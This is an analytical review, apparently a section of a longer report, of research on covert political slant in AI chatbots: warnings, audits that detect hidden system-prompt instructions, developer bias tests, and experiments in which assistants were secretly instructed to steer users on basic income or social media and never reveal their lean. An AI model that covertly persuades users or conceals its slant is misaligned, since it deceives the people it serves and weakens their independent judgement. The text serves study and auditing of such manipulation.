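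In the second experiment, telling people about the assistant's bias, either before they wrote or immediately afterwards, did not significantly reduce the shift in their opinions. If the 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups (no help, suggestions alone, suggestions with a warning, and suggestions with a later explanation), each group had about 274 people. That is enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.24 SD, or a somewhat smaller one because the researchers knew people's earlier opinions. A small reduction could therefore have gone undetected.

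Reports also differ on what the warning was about. Mor Naaman, the senior author, is quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* as saying that the message was "the AI is going to be (or was) biased". But the article describes a warning about misinformation, and Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because someone on guard against misinformation will look for false statements, and a slanted but accurate text has none.

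It isn't clear whether these suggestions were accurate, since neither the abstract nor the news reports mention a fact-check. Science News quoted one suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. Many opponents of the death penalty believe this, but the US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that the penalty is not unconstitutional in itself, so the suggestion states a disputed legal opinion as fact. The study is good evidence that people can miss a strong slant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of truthful framing.

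### Noticing a slant without resisting it

Fisher and colleagues found no significant link between whether people detected a model's bias and whether they changed their opinion or budget. They conclude that recognising bias did not reduce its effect, but their analysis could not have shown whether it did.

The analysis added a single term for detection, which shows whether people who detected bias moved further left or right overall, whichever model they used. Suppose noticing the bias halved its effect, so that the conservative model moved those people half a step to the right and the liberal model moved them half a step to the left. Averaged over both models, the reductions would cancel out and the detection term would be close to zero, just as it would if noticing made no difference. To test for resistance, the researchers would have to check whether the gap in opinion between users of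 the two slanted models was smaller among people who noticed the bias.

Even that comparison would show only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to notice. A model's most blatant replies might be both the easiest to notice and the most persuasive, which would hide any protection that noticing gave. People who were persuaded might also stop seeing the slant, which would make noticing look more protective than it was. The people who judged their model correctly also differed from the others in other ways. Among Democrats they were more often men, and among Republicans they were five years younger on average. Fisher and colleagues call the result correlational and say the sample may have been too small.

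The same problems affect their more hopeful finding, that people who know more about AI are less susceptible. They again added a single term, for whether people said they knew more about AI than most. It was significant at the 5% level in one of 12 analyses, for Democrats on the conservative-supported topics. With 12 independent tests and no real effect, the chance of at least one such result would be 46%. The significant result also means that Democrats who said they knew more about AI moved further left overall, not that either model affected them less.

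Knowing more about AI may not help people judge themselves. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. The study concerned test scores, not political opinions.

People can also resist manipulation without noticing it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested feedback that appeared during conversations with a manipulative chatbot. One version made people less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations, although they didn't flag more manipulation or show more awareness of it afterwards. So a study can't use either awareness or opinion shift as a measure of the other.

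### Nothing false and nothing to compare

False claims may do little to alert readers to slant. Costello and colleagues' participants rated a chatbot as no more biased when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one, even though about a quarter of its claims for the theory were false. If false claims don't alert people, their absence can't be the main reason that people miss slant in an accurate text. A direct test would add one false fact to some copies of a slanted text, as in the eight-text version of the bus experiment, and ask every reader about slant.

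Seeing a second version of the text may matter more. The annotators in JANUS could often tell which of two summaries gave too favourable an impression, but they could see both summaries and all six facts. A chatbot user usually sees only one answer. In the bookshop experiment, for example, the persuasive chatbot hedged its descriptions of unpromoted books, or added warnings to them, far more often than it did for promoted books. A shopper who read a lukewarm description could not tell that the same book would have sounded much better if the researchers had picked it for promotion.

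Checking the chatbot on another issue may not help users notice its slant either. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbot design, notes that the same model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. A user who knows a lot about one of these issues can't safely assume that the model leans the same way on the other.

Two studies suggest that seeing more than one version isn't always enough for people to notice the difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people did problem-solving tasks with two chatbots, one of which was much more inclined to agree with them. Most couldn't tell the chatbots' styles apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to features such as formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations. The researchers hadn't said whether the chatbots would differ, so participants had no particular reason to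 compare them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), chatbots moved towards users' opinions during a conversation, but users noticed much less movement than the researchers measured.

Both studies concern agreeableness, not political slant. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by showing some people a slanted answer alone and others the same answer beside one with the opposite slant. Suppose far more people in the second group called the original answer slanted, but few people called a balanced answer slanted when they saw it beside another balanced one. The lack of a comparison would then be a large part of why people don't notice slant.

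### Treating a chatbot as a reference work

People may also miss slant because they use chatbots to look things up, and someone looking for information may not watch for an argument. In the conversations about obscure topics in Fisher and colleagues' study, 81% of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion.

But the instructions had told participants to use the chatbot to learn about the topic, so the experiment itself encouraged this behaviour. When the same people discussed the city budget, only 20% asked for facts, and many more asked for the model's view. Comparing how often people noticed the bias in each task would have helped test the explanation, but the survey had only one question about bias, which covered both tasks.

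Jakesch and colleagues found that when the writing assistant argued against people's views, only 15% of them said it lacked knowledge or expertise. This fits the idea that people treat language models as authorities, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed the slant more often if they had trusted the model less. To test this, researchers could give everyone the same slanted answer, telling half that it came from a reference service and half that it came from an opinion column.

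### The effect of an agreeable tone

People may not notice bias in a chatbot that is polite and praises their questions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. This may have had more to do with what the chatbots said than how they said it, since disagreeing changes the content as well as the tone. The study also found that the agreeable chatbots' one-sided facts made people's opinions more extreme, while their validation made the conversation more enjoyable.

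*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found no difference in how often people called a chatbot objective without being asked. In their written reflections, 7% of those who used a flattering chatbot did so, as did 8% of those who used a less flattering one. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because few people mention objectivity unless asked, and a less flattering chatbot might not disagree with its user.

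*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asked people whether a chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but they were less accurate when it had disagreed, especially if the chatbot was on their own political side. The study suggests that a respectful tone may have softened the disagreement. But tone alone doesn't explain why the chatbot's political side mattered. People may have assumed that a chatbot on their side shared their view.

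Praise can influence people even when they know it is empty. Requarth describes a 1997 experiment in which a computer praised people's performance in a guessing game. Even those who knew that the praise had nothing to do with their performance rated the computer as more competent than did people who received ordinary feedback. None of these results shows that a friendly tone hides political slant. To test that, researchers would have to keep the facts and their order the same, change only the tone, and ask readers about slant.

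### Poor insight and poor memory

Even an attentive person may not know why they hold an opinion. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements, and often give a plausible reason instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In a similar example from Requarth, manipulated listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations as much as students'. The students admitted the influence, but most agents said they had relied on things like the property's features.

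The writing experiments fit this account, since opinions moved and most people denied any influence. But an average shift doesn't prove that the people who denied influence were wrong, as the example of a quarter of people moving two points shows. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 34% of people whose views matched the model's said that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 20% of those whose views didn't. To test whether people can tell how much they were influenced, researchers would have to check whether those who report more influence moved further, compared with a control group.

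People may also miss a change in their opinion because they misremember what they used to think. George Goethals and Richard Reckman showed this in a 1973 study in which high-school students discussed busing pupils to integrate schools. Students who changed their minds in the discussion tended to recall their earlier opinions as close to their new ones.

Jakesch and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of the same thing with a language model. They didn't ask for opinions in advance, to avoid committing people to an answer, so at the end they asked what participants had thought about social media *before* taking part. Random assignment should have made the groups' actual earlier opinions about the same, but the assistant shifted remembered opinions by 0.14 SD, compared with about 0.2 SD for current opinions. Chance could explain some of this, and people may have wanted to appear consistent.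 Still, it suggests that many people, if asked whether their opinion had changed, would sincerely say it hadn't.

Errors in recalling earlier opinions also affect how to read the finding that 10% of people who shared the model's view noticed its slant, compared with 30% of those who didn't. The researchers sorted people by the opinions they remembered holding, so someone the assistant had persuaded might appear among those who had agreed with it all along, and would be unlikely to call it unbalanced. A study that measured opinions beforehand, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment did, could avoid this problem. It could also ask people to recall their earlier answer and measure the error directly.

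### Partisans who see bias in balanced texts

Some people have the opposite problem and see bias that isn't there. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Each side thought the coverage was biased against it. This makes detection harder to measure, because partisans who correctly call an opposing text biased might have said the same about a balanced one.

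This could account for part of the gap between 10% and 30%. People who disagreed with the assistant may have been better at spotting its slant, or just more willing to object to it. No group received balanced suggestions, so the experiment can't show which. Fisher and colleagues included a neutral chatbot but didn't ask which way people thought it leaned.

A study of the bus measure could handle this by giving supporters and opponents either a balanced answer or one that favours the measure, and calculating detection separately for each side. Suppose 60% of opponents say the slanted answer favours supporters, and 45% say so about the balanced one. Among supporters, the figures are 25% and 10%. Opponents are more likely to say the slanted answer favours supporters, but supporters are better at telling the two answers apart. Although the difference is 15 points on both sides, *d′* is 0.61 for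 supporters and 0.38 for opponents.

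## Testing warnings and audits

If people often miss slant, others could point it out by warning users before they talk with a chatbot, or by auditing the chatbot, which means systematically checking its answers from outside. Neither method depends on the model following an instruction to be truthful. Such an instruction weakened a chatbot's case for conspiracy theories, but the chatbot still raised belief in them.

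### A notice about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The treatment group read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively, "emphasizing one side of an issue". They then had at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change their minds. A control group had the same kind of conversation without the notice.

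In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some of them also read which side the model would take. The table shows how much each notice reduced the shift towards the model's side, in points on a 100-point scale.

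| Experiment and notice | Reduction in the shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general notice | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 issues, general notice | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 issues, general notice and the model's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the notices cut the shift by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Trust in AI was 0.83 points out of 100 lower than in the control group. This difference was not significant, and its interval rules out a loss of more than about 2.4 points.

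The experiment detected no difference in effect between the notice that named the model's side and the one that didn't. But the published figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points on that difference, so naming the side could have nearly doubled the notice's effect without being detected.

The notice covers selective information as well as mistakes, so it is relevant to truthful framing. But Orchinik and Rand didn't limit the models to true claims or report how accurate the models' claims were. Some readers may have resisted because the notice made them doubt the facts, and such doubt would help less against a text in which every fact is correct.

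Participants may also have reported less change than they felt, to avoid looking gullible after reading about manipulation. The first experiment partly guards against this by including a choice between two housing charities for a $100 donation, but that was only one of the five questions in its outcome measure.

### Why the comparison is sounder than the percentage

Orchinik and Rand assigned the notice at random, so the difference between people who read it and people who didn't is a sound estimate of the notice's effect. The change within each group is not a sound estimate of the model's effect, because everyone talked with a persuasive model and there was no comparison group that didn't.

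The model's side also depended on the person's first answer. It argued for the statement if they had answered below 40, against it if above 60, and in a random direction otherwise. Someone who would normally answer 45 might happen to answer 35 the first time. The model would then argue for the statement, and if the person returned to 45, the data would show ten points of persuasion that the model did not cause. This effect is called regression to the mean. It should affect both groups equally, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes it.

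Dividing by the control group's change brings regression to the mean back into the estimate. Suppose the control group moves by 8 points, 2 of which are regression to the mean, and the group with the notice moves by 6. The notice appears to have removed 2 ÷ 8 = 25% of the shift. But the model caused only 6 of the 8 points, so the notice removed 2 ÷ 6 = 33% of the model's influence.

The method of averaging matters even more. To get 48%, Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each of 32 comparisons, such as one topic with one notice, and gave more weight to the more precise ones. When they averaged in points instead, the notices reduced the shift by 2.06 points, which is 24% of the control groups' average shift of 8.42 points. The two averages weight the comparisons differently, and the 8.42 figure has an interval from 0.50 to 16.34, so 24% isn't a better estimate than 48%.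 The notice clearly reduced persuasion, but "about half" is a rough estimate of how much.

### Telling people that a model is against them

A warning can also protect a mistaken belief. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief that they held and that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, argued for the economists' view over three replies. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible without fabricating evidence or deceiving anyone.

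Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read no warning. Another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. The third group read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read a stronger version, which added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

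Among people given nothing to read, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows how much less it fell in the other groups. The first row comes from the appendix to the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, and its interval was calculated from the published standard error.

| Notice | Reduction in points | 95% interval | Share of the 1.20 points |
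|---|---|---|---|
| General bias | 0.03 | −0.15 to 0.20 | 2% |
| Biased against the reader's party | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.44 | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's politics | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.51 | 28% |

Among people who had agreed strongly with the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who read no notice abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest notice. Judging by the transcripts, this may be because people who read that notice wrote more and argued more. There was little sign that they had stopped paying attention. Their trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 SD, and their willingness to have AI challenge their opinions again fell by 0.20 SD.

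These notices themselves used truthful framing. Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only facts and real photographs, yet the two groups got opposite impressions of the same company.

A politician could use the same tactic to discredit accurate answers. It would only partly discredit them, since people who read the strongest notice still moved about three-quarters as far as those who read no notice. "Accurate" here means matching the consensus among economists. At least one of the six beliefs, that the government should cut its spending as a household would, is partly a judgement about what the government ought to do.

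A study of warnings should therefore test their effect on good information as well as bad. Suppose a one-sided chatbot raises support for the bus measure by 8 points without a warning and 4 points with one. A second chatbot corrects a common error about the measure's cost and moves people's estimates 10 points closer to the truth. If the warning reduces that shift to 9 points, it has helped people discount slant specifically, but if it reduces the shift to 5, it has made them discount chatbots in general. Orchinik and Rand can't distinguish between the two because their models only argued for a side on contested issues.

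### Why some warnings fail

In the autocomplete experiment, warning people that a writing assistant was biased did not significantly reduce its effect on them. The apparent conflict with Orchinik and Rand's result has several possible explanations.

People may find it harder to discount an argument in their own essay than one from a chatbot. The slant in the autocomplete experiment was also less visible, because it came as suggestions during a writing task. Orchinik and Rand's participants met a model that openly argued with them, so they could see the behaviour the notice had described. The wording may also matter, since their notice explained that someone can set up a model to persuade, while the autocomplete warning may have concerned only misinformation. The autocomplete experiment was also small, so chance could have hidden a modest reduction.

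DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice failed even though the chatbot openly argued with people, so open argument isn't enough to make a warning work. The interval in the table runs from a 12% increase in persuasion to a 17% reduction, well short of Orchinik and Rand's 48%. The notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to fix and advised people to treat AI as a helpful tool, not a definitive source. It did not mention persuasion. In the earlier experiment on chatbot transparency, by contrast, disclosing a persuasive intent did reduce the chatbot's effect.

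Telling people that AI wrote a text doesn't seem to make it less persuasive either. In *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, Hedrih (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages changed their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

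These results suggest that a warning needs to mention an intention to persuade, but the studies also differed in their topics, models and tasks. None of them separates the effect of the warning's wording from the effects of the task and of how openly the model argues. Researchers could separate these by using one issue and one model, and randomly assigning people to a task, a degree of openness and a warning. If a warning reduced the shift by 0.15 SD in one task and not at all in another, detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 1,400 people in each of four groups. Measuring their opinions beforehand could cut this to about 500 per group.

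### Detecting a change in a model's answers

An audit doesn't rely on users noticing anything. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect whether a company has added hidden political instructions to a chatbot. They adapted a method that other researchers had developed to tell whether two systems use the same instructions. It needs only the chatbot's answers:

1. Write a few general questions about politics, such as how schools should set their priorities.
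2. Ask the chatbot each question several times, because its answers vary, and save them as the first batch.
3. Ask the same questions the same number of times at a later date to get a second batch.
4. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists.
5. Average the lists in each batch and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages. This is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as they diverge.
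6. Randomly shuffle the answers to each question between the two batches, calculate the similarity again, and repeat this many times.

The shuffles show how far apart two batches can be by chance alone. The auditor then calculates:

*p* = shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower ÷ all shuffles

For example, if the real similarity is 0.96 and 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.96 or lower, *p* is 0.003. Kröger and Barkett counted any *p* below 0.05 as a change.

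In their most relevant experiment, they gave models hidden instructions to sympathise with a political controversy without mentioning it. One instruction described the model as a trusted member of a community that had researched Pizzagate, and told it to let its values subtly guide its answers. The controversies included real events, such as Bridgegate, as well as false theories. The five questions were about general matters such as economic inequality, national identity and public safety, and none named a theory.

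| Model | Added instructions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |

(Kröger and Barkett write that a quarter of the pairs had identical instructions both times, but their results show 38 out of 100.)

A model's answers to other questions can therefore reveal the instruction even if the model doesn't mention the theory. Kröger and Barkett also modified xAI's long published instructions for Grok 4 to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The test detected this in all 37 trials, with no false alarms in 13 others. But all 37 used the same modification, so they don't show how well the test would detect others.

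### What a detected change means

The test shows whether answers have changed, not whether they have become biased. In earlier work with the same method, even typing errors in the hidden instructions could trigger it. A company might also trigger it with no political purpose, by telling its chatbot to write shorter answers or by switching to a newer model. An auditor who finds a change still has to read the answers or score both batches for slant.

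Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. At a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who checks an unchanged chatbot every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one. Dividing the threshold by the number of checks prevents this increase but makes small changes harder to detect.

Like the subtraction in JANUS, the comparison can miss latent slant, because both batches would contain it. It would also miss instructions that a company had added before the audit began. Kröger and Barkett tested only added instructions, so their experiments don't show how well the method would detect a change in political lean caused by retraining the model or giving it slanted documents to draw on.

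An auditor who asks only general questions could also miss a narrow instruction. Someone who wants to win the vote on the bus measure might tell the chatbot only to favour it. The chatbot's answers about inequality and national identity would probably stay the same, so the auditor would have to ask about buses.

### Answers that follow the user's wording

Auditors usually ask neutral questions, but users often don't. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to the political language in a question. They asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and scored the answers on a five-point scale from one side of the debate to the other.

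One test compared two versions of each question that differed only in their contested terms. One version might refer to "undocumented migrants" and the other to "illegal immigrants". The answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used, and the average gap between the two versions was 0.74 points. The gap was largest for the war in Gaza, at 1.10 points, and smallest for immigration, at 0.28.

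The wording changed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed models, which only their developers control. The rates were lower, at 9.8% and 1.2%, when models wrote free text, as they would for an ordinary user, than when they picked from a list of options. The open-weight figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which model scored the answers, so its size is uncertain, but the direction of the shift was the same with every scorer.

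Assumptions in the question had a larger effect. For instance, a model might answer a question about immigration differently if the question first mentions pressure on public services rather than economic growth. The average gap was 1.14 points, but part of it may reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. In the multiple-choice version, models rated their agreement with statements from each side. A model that agreed with everything would score 4 on a statement from one side and, after the researchers reversed the scale, 2 on a statement from the other. It would show a 2-point gap without having adapted to anyone. The terminology test avoids this problem because the question is the same in both versions.

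Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also told the models about the user. Describing the user as liberal or conservative moved the answers towards the user's side, with a gap of 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models and 0.61 to 0.68 for the two closed models in this part of the study. Race, gender, age and education made little difference.

An audit that asks only neutral questions could miss slant that depends on how the user words the question. For example, a model might average exactly 3, the middle of the scale, on neutral questions, but 3.4 for people who use one side's terms and 2.6 for people who use the other's. The audit would find the model balanced, although few committed partisans would see a balanced answer. An auditor should therefore ask each question in neutral words and in each side's words, and analyse the three sets separately, because pooling them could hide a change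 that moved the two partisan sets in opposite directions.

The study measured what models wrote and involved no users, so it doesn't show that people who receive answers in line with their own wording become more extreme.

### How developers test their own models

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measures political bias with pairs of requests from opposite sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare, and then to argue that the Act weakens it. A model does badly if it writes a detailed case for one side and a token case for the other. Anthropic's test also measures whether a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

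In November 2025, Anthropic scored Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 at 96%, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66% (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, gives 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company still runs such tests, and its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on political even-handedness.

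The scores depend on which model does the grading. Anthropic used Claude, even though Claude was also one of the models under test, so it had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's ranking therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts a polite evasion as equal treatment. Gaps of two or three points between the leading models are too small to take seriously unless we know how much the graders disagreed about those models.

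OpenAI published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models on this test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). A percentage reduction doesn't show how much bias remains, and it can't be compared with Anthropic's scores, which measure something different. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the American midterm elections, still refers to the 2025 test and gives no newer results.

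A high score for even-handedness can hide a consistent lean. Suppose a model treats the two sides equally in 95% of 1,000 pairs. The other 50 pairs might favour the left 25 times and the right 25 times, or they might all favour the left. The model would score 95% either way, so developers should also publish how many failures favoured each side.

A model can also treat opposite requests equally while telling each side what it wants to hear. For example, it could write equally good essays for both sides without either reader learning anything about the other case. Checking whether the answers mention opposing perspectives makes this less likely, as long as developers report that result separately.

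Paired requests also can't measure framing in the answer to a neutral question, because the question has no opposite to pair it with. If someone asks what the bus measure would do, the answer could put every benefit first and the route closures last, and paired requests wouldn't reveal that slant.

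## Measuring covert persuasion in ordinary use

An auditor who finds slanted answers still doesn't know how far they have moved public opinion, which depends on how many people receive them and how persuasive they are. Most experiments on chatbot persuasion don't measure how many people would receive such answers in ordinary use, because the researchers pay participants to discuss a chosen issue.

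Outside an experiment, a chatbot must either wait for a user to raise a political issue or bring it up unprompted, which people may notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla give an example in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The *New York Times* soon ran a column about it.

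### From one conversation to a population

If a chatbot has no effect on people who never receive its argument, its average effect on all users is:

average effect = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose a conversation with a slanted chatbot raises support for the bus measure by 8 points, and 5% of the city's voters have such a conversation. Average support among all voters rises by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 points. An experiment that paid every participant to discuss the measure with the chatbot would find an 8-point rise.

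*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parts the "receive" and "accept" steps. Researchers can't always measure them in separate studies and multiply the results, because people who ask a chatbot about a ballot measure may be easier or harder to persuade than people paid to discuss it.

### An assistant with a hidden goal

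Velez and colleagues measured both steps together. They built an AI assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. For four weeks in the summer of 2026, participants got used to it by doing paid tasks such as planning trips and looking up economic data. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

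The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 1,106 people used the assistant without this instruction.
- The other 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey. Everyone else had a conversation about autumn at that point.

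Under the hidden instruction, the assistant had to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and then add one or two sentences about UBI "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because everyday questions about work and money offer openings to mention it. Participants in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

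| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is only just statistically significant. The planned test was one-sided, covering only a shift in the expected direction, and gave *p* = 0.025. A two-sided test would have given a *p* of about 0.05, the usual threshold. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed a significant effect.

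The upper end of the interval is more informative, since it shows that the covert effect was probably no more than about a fifth of the overt one. The researchers could estimate the effect this precisely because they had asked people about UBI repeatedly before the treatment began.

The last row of the table treats the question about $1,500 a month as a vote and counts neutral answers as votes against. A supporter who became unsure therefore counts as a lost vote, which helps explain how a shift of half a point could change so many votes. For covert persuasion, the interval runs from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7. An effect of one percentage point could decide a close election, but the experiment doesn't establish that covert persuasion had an effect on votes.

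### How often the argument came up

The assistant mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered a mention. After five weeks, only a third had encountered one. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. They estimate that reaching as many people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

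The share of conversations that touch on a topic is a poor guide to the share of people it reaches. People in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. If mentions of UBI had been scattered at random among them, the share of people who encountered at least one would have been:

1 − 0.966⁶⁵ ≈ 0.89, or 89%

The real figure was 60%, because some people used the assistant much more than others and some kept returning to the same topics. A researcher who knows only how often a topic comes up should therefore expect it to reach fewer people than this formula gives.

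The cautious instruction also kept mentions rare. A classifier found about 18 conversations per person over the eight weeks with messages that could have led the assistant to bring up UBI, and the assistant mentioned it in only 11% of them. Many of these opportunities may have been weak, but a bolder instruction could have reached more people, at a greater risk of making them suspicious.

### Correcting for exposure

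An average over the whole covert group understates the effect on the people the assistant reached. For their correction, Velez and colleagues counted a person as reached if the assistant had argued its assigned side in at least one conversation. This is stricter than counting mentions, because the assistant sometimes brought up UBI without clearly taking its side. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share reached by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on the other 49%, then:

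0.034 = 0.51 × effect on those reached + 0.49 × 0

effect on those reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.14 SD. The result averages over people who had one such conversation and people who had several, so it isn't the effect of a single conversation.

The correction relies on two assumptions. The first is that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If the more hedged mentions also changed opinions, part of the 0.034 came from people whom the calculation treats as unreached, and the effect on those who heard the argument was smaller than 0.07. The second is that the instruction didn't prevent anyone from hearing an argument they would otherwise have heard. This is easy to accept because the unmodified assistant made such an argument to only about 1% of its users.

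The correction starts from the randomly assigned groups. Comparing people in the covert group who heard an argument with those who didn't would be less reliable, because whether they heard it depended on what they chose to talk about.

### Why the effect was small even for people it reached

One overt conversation had about 10.6 times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Correcting for exposure explains a factor of about two and leaves a factor of about five, so rare exposure can't be the whole explanation.

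The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an overt one. A chatbot limited to a sentence or two can't supply the many facts that make long conversations persuasive. The models could persuade people when they argued openly. In a separate test before the launch, one overt conversation about UBI shifted opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

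Timing probably explains part of the gap too. People answered the questions immediately after the overt conversation, but days or weeks after most of the covert arguments. Among the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after the correction for exposure. Among those with an opening in the previous week, it was 0.059 SD before the correction. This pattern fits an effect that faded quickly, but it is only suggestive because the groups weren't randomly assigned.

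The overt effect may have faded too, but the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. So the tenfold difference compares a fresh effect with one that had partly worn off, and nobody knows how large the difference would have been a month later. Demand effects may also have inflated the overt result.

Velez and colleagues also argue that hearing more arguments made no difference. They used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the covert effect was no larger in the top third. Across the whole group, the effect was 0.034 SD from an average of about 1.2 such conversations. If every conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have moved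 only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference. The result is therefore compatible both with additional conversations having no effect and with each one adding as much as the first.

### A one-sided answer about social media

A side experiment on the same platform came closer to testing framing. In July, before the UBI treatment began, the researchers randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of the assistant and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version had hidden instructions to argue that social media benefits mental health, volunteer no harms, steer web searches towards favourable sources and never reveal its lean. The other version gave benefits and harms roughly equal weight.

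Both groups received information about the same subject, so this comparison reflects emphasis much more than a comparison with a chat about autumn does. It still doesn't isolate framing, because only one version had an instruction to persuade, neither had a fixed set of facts to draw on, and the researchers report no check of the answers' accuracy.

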